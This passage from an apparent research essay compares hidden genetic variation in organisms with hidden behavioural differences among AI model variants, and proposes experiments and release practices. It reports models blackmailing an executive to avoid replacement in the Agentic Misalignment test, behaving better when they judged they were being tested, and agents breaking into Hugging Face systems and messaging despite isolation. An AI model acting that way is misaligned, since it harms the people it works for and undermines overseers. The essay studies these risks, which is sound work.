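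The results differed by breeding method. Studies that isolated additive genetic variance, the part that passes predictably from parents to offspring, found a decrease in new environments (−0.45, interval −0.86 to −0.04). Studies that measured all the variance between families or clones found an increase, but the interval included zero (0.40, −0.18 to 0.98). This broader measure is probably the better guide for AI, because copying a model preserves every weight and every interaction between weights, whereas a sexual organism passes on only half its genes, which breaks up particular combinations. But the broader measure also includes effects with no clear counterpart in AI, such as a mother's influence on her young and the harm that inbreeding does under stress.

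Other work also finds that the effect depends on the case. *Species-specific effects of thermal stress on the expression of genetic variation* tested six plant and animal species under heat or cold stress. Genetic variation changed in 25 of 75 analyses, rising in 11 and falling in 14, and most of the changes were in one clonal species. Johansson, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability and developmental plasticity*, raised damselflies from northern Sweden and north-western Poland under the day lengths of both regions. Whether the day length was new to a population did not affect its genetic variation, but the northern day length, which signals a short summer, increased variation in the directions in which northern and southern populations had already diverged.

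A 2017 survey of animal studies, *Environmental stress correlates with increases in both genetic and residual variances*, is more favourable to release. Residual variance is what remains after geneticists have accounted for genes, and it includes the effects of chance. If both variances rise together, individuals differ more, but genes may explain no larger a share of the difference than before. An AI developer who sees more varied behaviour after a deployment shift should therefore check whether each variant's own behaviour has also become less consistent.

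Biology therefore has no general rule that new conditions widen inherited differences. New conditions widened them in some good examples and narrowed them in about as many. There is some reason to expect widening where the new conditions put real strain on a trait that had looked uniform.

### Sixteen models in one scenario

Earlier sections showed that closely related AI models sometimes diverge under new conditions. Copies of an image classifier diverged on pixelated photographs but hardly at all on objects in odd settings, and copies of GPT-4.1 diverged when researchers changed a few words of a prompt. Neither test gave the models new tools or more autonomy.

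*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a well-known test from Anthropic, gave 16 models control of an invented company's email account, but the models came from several developers and were not siblings. In the main scenario, a model read that an executive planned to replace it and also came across a damaging fact about the executive's private life. Over 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

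Other models did it far less, but their rates are hard to compare. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them and found rates of 9% and 1%. Llama 4 Maverick, also tested on an adapted version, had a rate of 12%. A low rate could mean that a model had better values, that it followed the plot less well, or that the changed scenario was less tempting.

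The differences count as cryptic only if the models had looked alike before, and in a sense they had. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over the company's goals, blackmail almost disappeared. But finding no blackmail in 100 runs only rules out true rates above about 3%. The models' rates of blackmail under ordinary conditions may have differed a hundredfold, and a test of this size would have missed it.

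The scenario was also contrived, as Lynch and colleagues made clear. They placed the damaging fact where the model would find it, closed off the milder ways of reaching its goal, and reported that they knew of no such case in real use at the time. Some models noticed that the scenario was contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, or it may be more willing to play along with a story it finds convincing. The second explanation would favour the context view.

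On a log-odds scale, the five high rates run from 1.3 (79%) to 3.2 (96%), a range of about 1.9. Instructions that explicitly forbade this kind of conduct lowered the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a change of 3.7. A few lines of text therefore had about twice as much effect as the choice among those five models. Models from competing companies all gave way to the same pressure, which fits the common-fault view and the context view equally well. The wide range of rates supports the stored-difference view less than it seems to, because a comparison across companies mixes differences in training data, size, skill and safety training, and none of the 16 models had a twin in the study.

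### Agents that diverge during one evaluation

Agents can behave differently even when their weights may be identical. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the evaluation had taken part in the break-in, which means about 500 had not.

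If all the agents ran on the same weights, the split cannot reflect stored differences between variants and must have come from chance, the work each agent was given, or what each had read. If more than one model took part, the weights could explain some of the split, but only to the extent that copies of one model joined more often than copies of another. The headline figure does not distinguish between these two cases.

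The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, although they were supposed to work in isolation. An agent that read others' plans was in a different situation from one that did not, so the choices of the 1,200 agents were not separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the conduct of any two of them. With n = 1,200 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 121, so the whole group provides about as much evidence as ten independent agents.

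Communication between agents can also cause sudden changes in behavior without any hidden variation. If 1,200 independent agents each had a 58% chance of joining, between 660 and 730 would nearly always join. If agents tend to follow one another, a handful might join on one occasion and almost all of them on the next, depending on what the first few did, even though the agents and their weights were the same. A company that saw the two outcomes a week apart might look for a change in the model when there had been none.

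### A constant gap that looks sudden

Differences between variants can also seem to appear suddenly because small probabilities of misbehavior are hard to tell apart in testing. Suppose two models have log-odds of −9 and −7 of misbehaving in a familiar task, which means they misbehave in 0.012% and 0.091% of tasks. In a test of 200 tasks, the first has a 98% chance of never misbehaving and the second an 83% chance, so usually neither will misbehave. A tester would need about 10,000 tasks to see the difference, and would still expect only about one case from the first model and nine from the second.

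Now suppose that new tools and less supervision add the same amount, 7, to both models' log-odds of misbehaving. The models then misbehave in 12% and 50% of tasks, and 200 tasks are more than enough to tell them apart. The gap in log-odds is 2 both before and after the shift. The table shows the effect of shifts of other sizes.

| Added to both models' log-odds | First model misbehaves in | Second model misbehaves in | Gap in percentage points |
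|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012% | 0.091% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 5% | 4 |
| 6 | 5% | 27% | 22 |
| 7 | 12% | 50% | 38 |
| 8 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 12 | 95% | 99% | 4 |

Conditions change by equal amounts from 0 to 8, but almost all of the visible change comes in the second half. A developer who added autonomy in steady steps would see two well-behaved models for a while and then two very different ones. In the last row, the models look as similar as they did at the start, because under enough pressure both misbehave nearly every time. Severe stress can likewise push every individual in a population into the same response, which may explain some of the biological cases in which stress reduced genetic variance.

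Whether this counts as release depends on the scale. In log-odds, only the mean shifted, as in the earlier example of two variants whose odds rise by the same factor. The difference existed beforehand, as the stored-difference view claims, but the new conditions did not widen it on this scale, and it was hidden only because the test was too small. Percentage points still matter more when choosing which model to deploy, because they determine how many people are harmed.

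The same arithmetic affects the daisy results. Walter and colleagues modelled survival on an underlying scale much like log-odds, then converted the variance back to actual survival and divided it by the square of the average. If two families have survival rates of 95% and 98% at home, a new environment that lowers both by 2.2 units on the underlying scale leaves them at about 29% and 44%. The gap grows from 3 points to 15, and the variance relative to the squared average grows more than a hundredfold, although the distance between the families on the underlying scale has not changed. Walter and colleagues chose the right measure for their purpose, because natural selection acts on actual survival, but some of the rise they found could come from this conversion.

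A shift can also widen the gap itself. If new tools add 7 to the first model's log-odds of misbehaving and 9 to the second's, the first misbehaves in 12% of tasks and the second in 88%, and the gap in log-odds has doubled from 2 to 4. A developer who had seen two clean records of 200 tasks could not tell this case from one in which the gap had been 4 all along. Results from before the shift therefore seldom show whether the gap has widened, unless the test was large enough or hard enough to produce some failures from each model.

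### Longer tasks and fewer checks

Autonomy usually means longer tasks, and length alone can widen a visible gap. Suppose one variant oversteps its permissions in one step out of 10,000 and another in one step out of 1,000, and that each step is independent. They overstep in 0.1% and 1% of 10-step tasks, but in 9.5% and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Each variant's rate per step stays the same, just as the mutant algae lost the same amount per hour in every condition. Reports that give only a rate per task can therefore make a model seem to get worse when only its tasks have grown longer.

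Real steps are not independent, so the calculation could overstate or understate the effect of long tasks. An agent that meets the same obstacle many times might overstep at the first attempt or never, in which case the effect is smaller than calculated. If an agent treats its own earlier shortcut as a precedent, the effect would be larger.

Supervision can hide differences as a capacitor does. Suppose the two variants attempt something forbidden in 1% and 10% of tasks, and a human reviewer stops 99 of every 100 attempts. The forbidden action then goes through in 0.01% and 0.1% of tasks, and both variants look safe. If the company removes the reviewer to save time, the rates return to 1% and 10% at once. This is as close as ordinary deployment comes to Rutherford and Lindquist's flies, because a single decision releases a difference that was already there but hidden.

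Rutherford and Lindquist could not see their flies' hidden tendencies until HSP90 failed, but a company can see its models' tendencies while a reviewer is still in place if it records blocked attempts as well as completed actions. Over 200 tasks, those records would show about two attempts from the first variant and twenty from the second. They would not help with conditional misalignment, because the model makes no attempts until its cue appears.

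### One update for every copy

The remaining cause of suddenness is that a developer can give every copy of a model a new tool on the same day. A plant species, by contrast, spreads up a mountain over many generations, and a few seeds meet the new conditions before the rest do.

Suppose copies of the first model in the table handle 100,000 tasks a day and misbehave about 12 times. If an overnight update adds 7 to the log-odds of misbehavior, they will misbehave about 12,000 times a day. This jump requires no variation between copies, since they all have the same weights. A sudden wave of incidents is therefore not evidence that models had accumulated hidden differences in values. It may mean only that many identical copies changed conditions at the same time.

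An update can still expose differences between variants if several of them receive it, as in the earlier example of three assistants that all gained control of a computer. Something similar would happen if several companies adopted the same software for running agents.

Developers often change a model's weights and tools in the same update, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a change in behavior. To learn whether the new tools revealed a difference that already existed, a company would first have to give them to the old weights.

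How suddenly the change appears depends partly on how the company releases the tool. If the company gave it to 1% of copies first, those copies would handle 1,000 tasks on the first day and misbehave in about 120 of them, when the old rate would have produced perhaps one case in eight days. The company would get a clear warning with a hundredth of the harm of a full release. Such a trial works only for the model and kind of work tested. A company with several variants would have to include copies of each, since the variant it left out might be the one with log-odds of −7.

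## An experiment that would separate the three views

The AI studies each cover part of the question. For example, Chang and colleagues compared sibling models but never gave them new tools, and Vo and colleagues followed lineages but planted the trait they tracked. To separate the three views, researchers would have to start from one model, let its descendants change separately, and then test them all several times under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Microbiologists have already done this with bacteria.

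### Twelve bacterial lines and three sugars

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and grew them all with glucose as their only food. After 2,000 generations they were about 35% fitter than the ancestor, and any two populations typically differed by only about 3%. In *Adaptation and Divergence in Experimental Populations of the Bacterium Escherichia coli* (1993), Travisano examined whether this similarity hid differences. He took one cell line from each population and made it compete with the ancestor on glucose and on two sugars that were absent during those 2,000 generations.

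He measured fitness as the change, over one day of growth, in the log-odds that a cell in the flask belonged to the evolved line rather than the ancestor. He repeated each competition four to six times. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, gives the share of the variance between single measurements that came from lasting differences between lines.

| Sugar | Average advantage over the ancestor | Variance between lines | Share due to lines |
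|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (familiar) | 1.32 | 0.005 | 8% |
| Maltose (new) | 0.00 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Lactose (new) | 1.86 | 4.58 | 70% |

On maltose the lines were, on average, exactly as fit as the ancestor, but the fitness of individual lines ranged from −1.64 to 0.94, and the differences recurred when Travisano repeated the competitions. A line's rank on glucose hardly predicted its rank on maltose (rank correlation 0.09). Cells break down the two sugars in much the same way but absorb them differently, and the lines had apparently improved their glucose uptake in different ways. In *Long-Term Experimental Evolution in Escherichia Coli. IV*, Travisano and Lenski (1996) tested the lines on glucose and 11 other nutrients and found at least six distinct types.

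In the reverse experiment, Travisano grew 12 new populations from the same ancestor on maltose, and they did not vary in this way when he moved them to glucose. In *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments. I*, all six populations that had evolved on glucose alone changed in the same direction, becoming less fit on lactose alone. A researcher who tested only one new condition could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

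### Twenty lineages of one model

An AI version would begin with a frozen copy of one safety-trained model, the ancestor. It should already have gone through several updates of the kind the experiment will use, because otherwise the first updates might change every lineage in the same way. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes a similar precaution in a study of adaptation to temperature. Lenski and a colleague used a strain already adapted to the laboratory, so that general adaptation to laboratory life would not obscure the effect of temperature.

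The researchers then start 20 lineages from the ancestor and update each one ten times, saving a copy after every update. Each update is a round of fine-tuning on ordinary work, with a new random seed and a new random sample from one shared pool of data. The samples need to differ because the twins in the jailbreak study, which saw the same examples in a different order, turned out almost identical. The pool should contain nothing about the conduct under study, such as exceeding permissions.

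The researchers test ten of the lineages on familiar tasks after each update. If an update has visibly changed the model's behavior, they discard that update and train a replacement. The other ten lineages keep every update, much as the yeast lines in the *HTZ1* experiment kept nearly every mutation. If models in the two groups vary equally widely under new conditions, testing on familiar tasks does little to limit hidden differences.

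The experiment needs a strict definition of "no visible change", because a small test will usually miss a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test instead. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and treat two models as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large. The paper also applies the method to two samples of answers from a single model. Any difference found there is a false alarm, so this comparison measures how often the method raises them.

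At the end, the researchers test the ancestor and all 20 lineages under the familiar conditions and four new ones, such as extra tools, much longer tasks, no human reviewer, and all three together. Each model does four separate runs of 50 tasks in each condition, starting each run with an empty memory, for a total of 21,000 tasks. Testing the lineages again as they stood after the second and fifth updates would add 40,000. The researchers should also record whether each model had the skill to misbehave, and include a control model with a planted tendency to confirm that the tests can detect one.

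### Four sources of difference

The results fit a simple statistical model:

log-odds of misconduct = condition + lineage + lineage-by-condition + run

The condition term is the average for all lineages under one set of conditions. The lineage term is how much better or worse one lineage does across all conditions, and the lineage-by-condition term is how much better or worse it does under one set of conditions in particular. The run term covers differences between runs of the same lineage under the same conditions.

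Suppose the condition term is −7 for familiar work and −2 for the new job. One lineage is 0.5 worse than average everywhere and a further 1.5 worse in the new job. In one run of the new job, it does 0.3 better than usual. Its log-odds of misbehaving in that run are −2 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.3, so it misbehaves in about 43% of tasks. Without the lineage-by-condition term, it would misbehave in about 14%.

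*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) fits a similar statistical model to AI systems. It splits the results of 34 models under six conditions into effects of model family, condition, the interaction of the two, and a remainder. But because it groups models by family, differences between models in the same family end up in the remainder along with the noise. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models' answers, researchers who run each case only once cannot separate the noise between runs from other effects. The experiment therefore needs repeated runs, because the run term distinguishes the context view from the stored-difference view.

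A small average effect can hide large effects in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 safety outcomes from models running inside different scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. The average effect of the scaffold was negligible, but it reached 47.5 percentage points for one combination of model and benchmark. This was the most extreme result among many combinations, so chance may have inflated it.

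A large interaction does not by itself show release, because it also appears when lineages only change rank, as nearly all the *HTZ1* lines did. The researchers therefore need to estimate the spread between lineages in each condition and compare the new conditions with the familiar ones.

### What each view predicts

| Measurement | Stored differences | Common fault | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest term | Lineage-by-condition | Condition | Run |
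| Average change in new conditions | Any size, even zero | Large, and the ancestor changes too | Varies with details of the task |
| Spread between lineages, in log-odds | Much wider than in familiar conditions | Small in both | No wider than chance differences between runs |
| Order of the lineages in a second run | Mostly the same | Few real differences to put in order | Different |
| Spread after more updates | Wider | About the same | About the same |

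The results would probably be mixed. All four terms could be sizeable, and a tendency to delete records might follow a different pattern from a tendency to ignore a stop instruction. The useful result would be an estimate of how much each term contributes to each kind of conduct.

Testing the ancestor in the new job helps show when a shared fault arose. If the ancestor misbehaves as often as its descendants, the fault existed before the lineages separated. If it behaves well and all 20 descendants behave badly, the updates must have pushed every lineage in the same direction.

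If all the models changed together, the cause could be their shared ancestor or the new conditions, which might produce the same response in any competent model. The researchers could reduce this ambiguity by founding more lineages from a second ancestor with different pretraining data. Biologists used such a design in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*. They took four natural strains of *E. coli*, made three altered versions of each, and evolved three populations of every version, including the originals, in each of four environments. This let them separate the effects of distant ancestry, recent mutations, adaptation and chance. For AI models, the pretraining run would be the distant ancestry and recent fine-tuning the recent mutations. If lineages from the second ancestor did not share the fault, the first ancestor's training would be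 the likely cause. If they did share it, the cause would remain unclear, since different companies' training data overlap.

### How many tasks, runs and lineages

A model that never misbehaves in 200 tasks could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 1.5%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of a clean record. Two clean records are therefore weak evidence that the models are identical. If all 20 lineages have clean records, their average rate is probably below 0.075%, but one of them could still misbehave in 1.4% of tasks, since a lineage with that rate has a 6% chance of completing 200 tasks without a failure. Clean records also give no usable estimate of log-odds, so the familiar test must produce some failures.

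In the new conditions, sampling error makes the models look more different than they are. If a model's true rate is 10%, its measured rate over 200 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Sampling variance adds to the true variance, so if the lineages' measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation is about √(5² − 2.1²) = 4.5 points.

Both calculations assume that the 200 tasks are independent. If they are variations on a few scenarios, the results are much less informative. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. At three times, the standard error would be 6.4 points, and chance alone could explain the whole observed spread of 5. The 200 tasks would be worth only about 22 independent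 ones, and a clean record would be compatible with a rate of up to about 13%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates the error by resampling whole questions, so that all versions of a question stay together.

Testing more tasks doesn't make up for having too few lineages. The table shows which true standard deviations are compatible with an observed standard deviation of 5 points, if the rates follow a bell curve and the researchers have measured each rate exactly.

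| Lineages | Compatible true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 to 31 points |
| 6 | 3.1 to 12 points |
| 12 | 3.5 to 8.5 points |
| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 points |

Fox and Lenski explain that Lenski could have split his 12 populations between two treatments, but he thought six would be too few to measure how much replicate populations differ. In the yeast experiment, Richardson and colleagues found that their estimates of spread changed little once they had about half of their 79 lines. Twenty lineages is therefore a compromise. The comparison between tested and untested lineages is the weakest part of the design because, with ten in each half, one half's standard deviation would have to be about twice the other's before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

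The number of runs needed per lineage depends on how repeatable the differences are. Suppose lasting differences between lineages account for 30% of the variance between single runs. With 20 lineages, a standard analysis at the 5% significance level would detect them about 37% of the time with two runs per lineage and about 85% of the time with four. If they accounted for 80%, roughly as they did for the bacteria on maltose, two runs would be plenty.

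### Models that already exist

Several public collections of models allow a partial test. The largest, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,050 pretrained models, made from 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three random seeds each. Even among the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to two percentage points for some recipes. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably for any one recipe, but pooling all 25 would give a good estimate if the spread is similar across recipes. Magnusson and colleagues tested the models mainly on multiple-choice questions, and none has had safety training.

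*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides more siblings, with ten seeds at each of five sizes and 154 saved stages of each run. The siblings reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. At the end of training, their agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, two siblings would choose the same option about 62% of the time. The models also varied widely on tests of gender bias, but the researchers suspect that the tests were unreliable. These models have no safety training either, and the largest has only 410 million parameters.

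The models from the jailbreak study are the most useful because they have been through safety training. Chang and colleagues released the weights and a judge's label for each prompt, though not the models' answers. Their full prompt set includes 1,240 plain harmful requests as well as the jailbreaks. Researchers could treat the plain requests as the familiar condition and the jailbreaks as the new one. They could then pick models that refuse the plain requests equally often and measure how much they differ on the jailbreaks.

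The judge's errors would still be a problem, since it missed many refusals. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), more data reduces the error from the choice of questions, wording and repeats, but not the error from the scoring method. Researchers would therefore need at least one other judge. Even then, they would be testing only a change of prompt, because none of these collections contains a chain of successive updates and none of the studies behind them gave the models tools to act with.

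### Decisions about release

The three views lead to different advice on how many sibling models to test. If the stored-difference view is right, a sibling's good test results are weak evidence about the model a company plans to release, so the company must test every variant it deploys and repeat the tests after each update. If the common-fault view is right, testing one variant is enough, and the money is better spent on testing it on more kinds of new work. If the context view is right, one variant is also enough, but the company must run it many times, including long runs in which it keeps its notes.

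A company that wants to know how a training recipe usually turns out needs several pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues estimate that using one model's overall jailbreak rate to predict the recipe's average gives a standard error of 3.44 points, while using the average of three models from separate runs gives 1.99 points. Attack rankings also vary between runs. When one attack beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a different run of the same recipe, but only 2.2% of the time on the first model's twin.

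To decide which advice to follow, a company could run the repeat test described earlier, in which five siblings do the new job twice. By luck alone, the two rankings would match exactly about once in 120 trials, and would differ by a single swap between neighbours about 3% of the time. A matching order would suggest stored differences. If the order changed, the siblings might be nearly identical or their runs might vary a lot, and the size of the differences between runs would help to tell which.

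The more a company has tested a model, the faster it can safely add autonomy. After 200 clean tasks, the model's rate of misconduct could still be 1.5%. If a new level of autonomy added 2 to the log-odds of misconduct, the rate could reach about 10%. After 3,000 clean tasks, the rate is probably below 0.1%, and the same step would raise it to at most 0.7%.

Until the company tries a step, it can only guess how much that step will add. On the common-fault view, it can measure the effect on one variant and assume the others will respond alike, but on the stored-difference view, it must measure every variant at each step. On the context view, the length of each run matters more than the number of steps, because a model that behaves well on its first day may not after a month with the same notes. The company could then limit how long an agent works before someone checks or clears its memory.

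Training on the new work may reduce stored differences but probably would not remove them. Travisano also founded three new populations from each of his 12 glucose lines and grew all 36 on maltose for 1,000 generations. Adaptation to maltose affected their fitness almost five times as much as ancestry did, but ancestry still mattered about three times as much as chance.

Whichever view is right, a company should keep the ancestor. Storing its weights is cheap, and running it in every test gives a fixed point of comparison. If its results change although its weights have not, the company should look for the cause in the tools, the tasks or the scoring. The ancestor can also replace a faulty descendant if the fault arose in later updates and the ancestor has passed tests on the new work. On the common-fault view, the ancestor probably has the same fault, so the company would need a backup with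 different pretraining.
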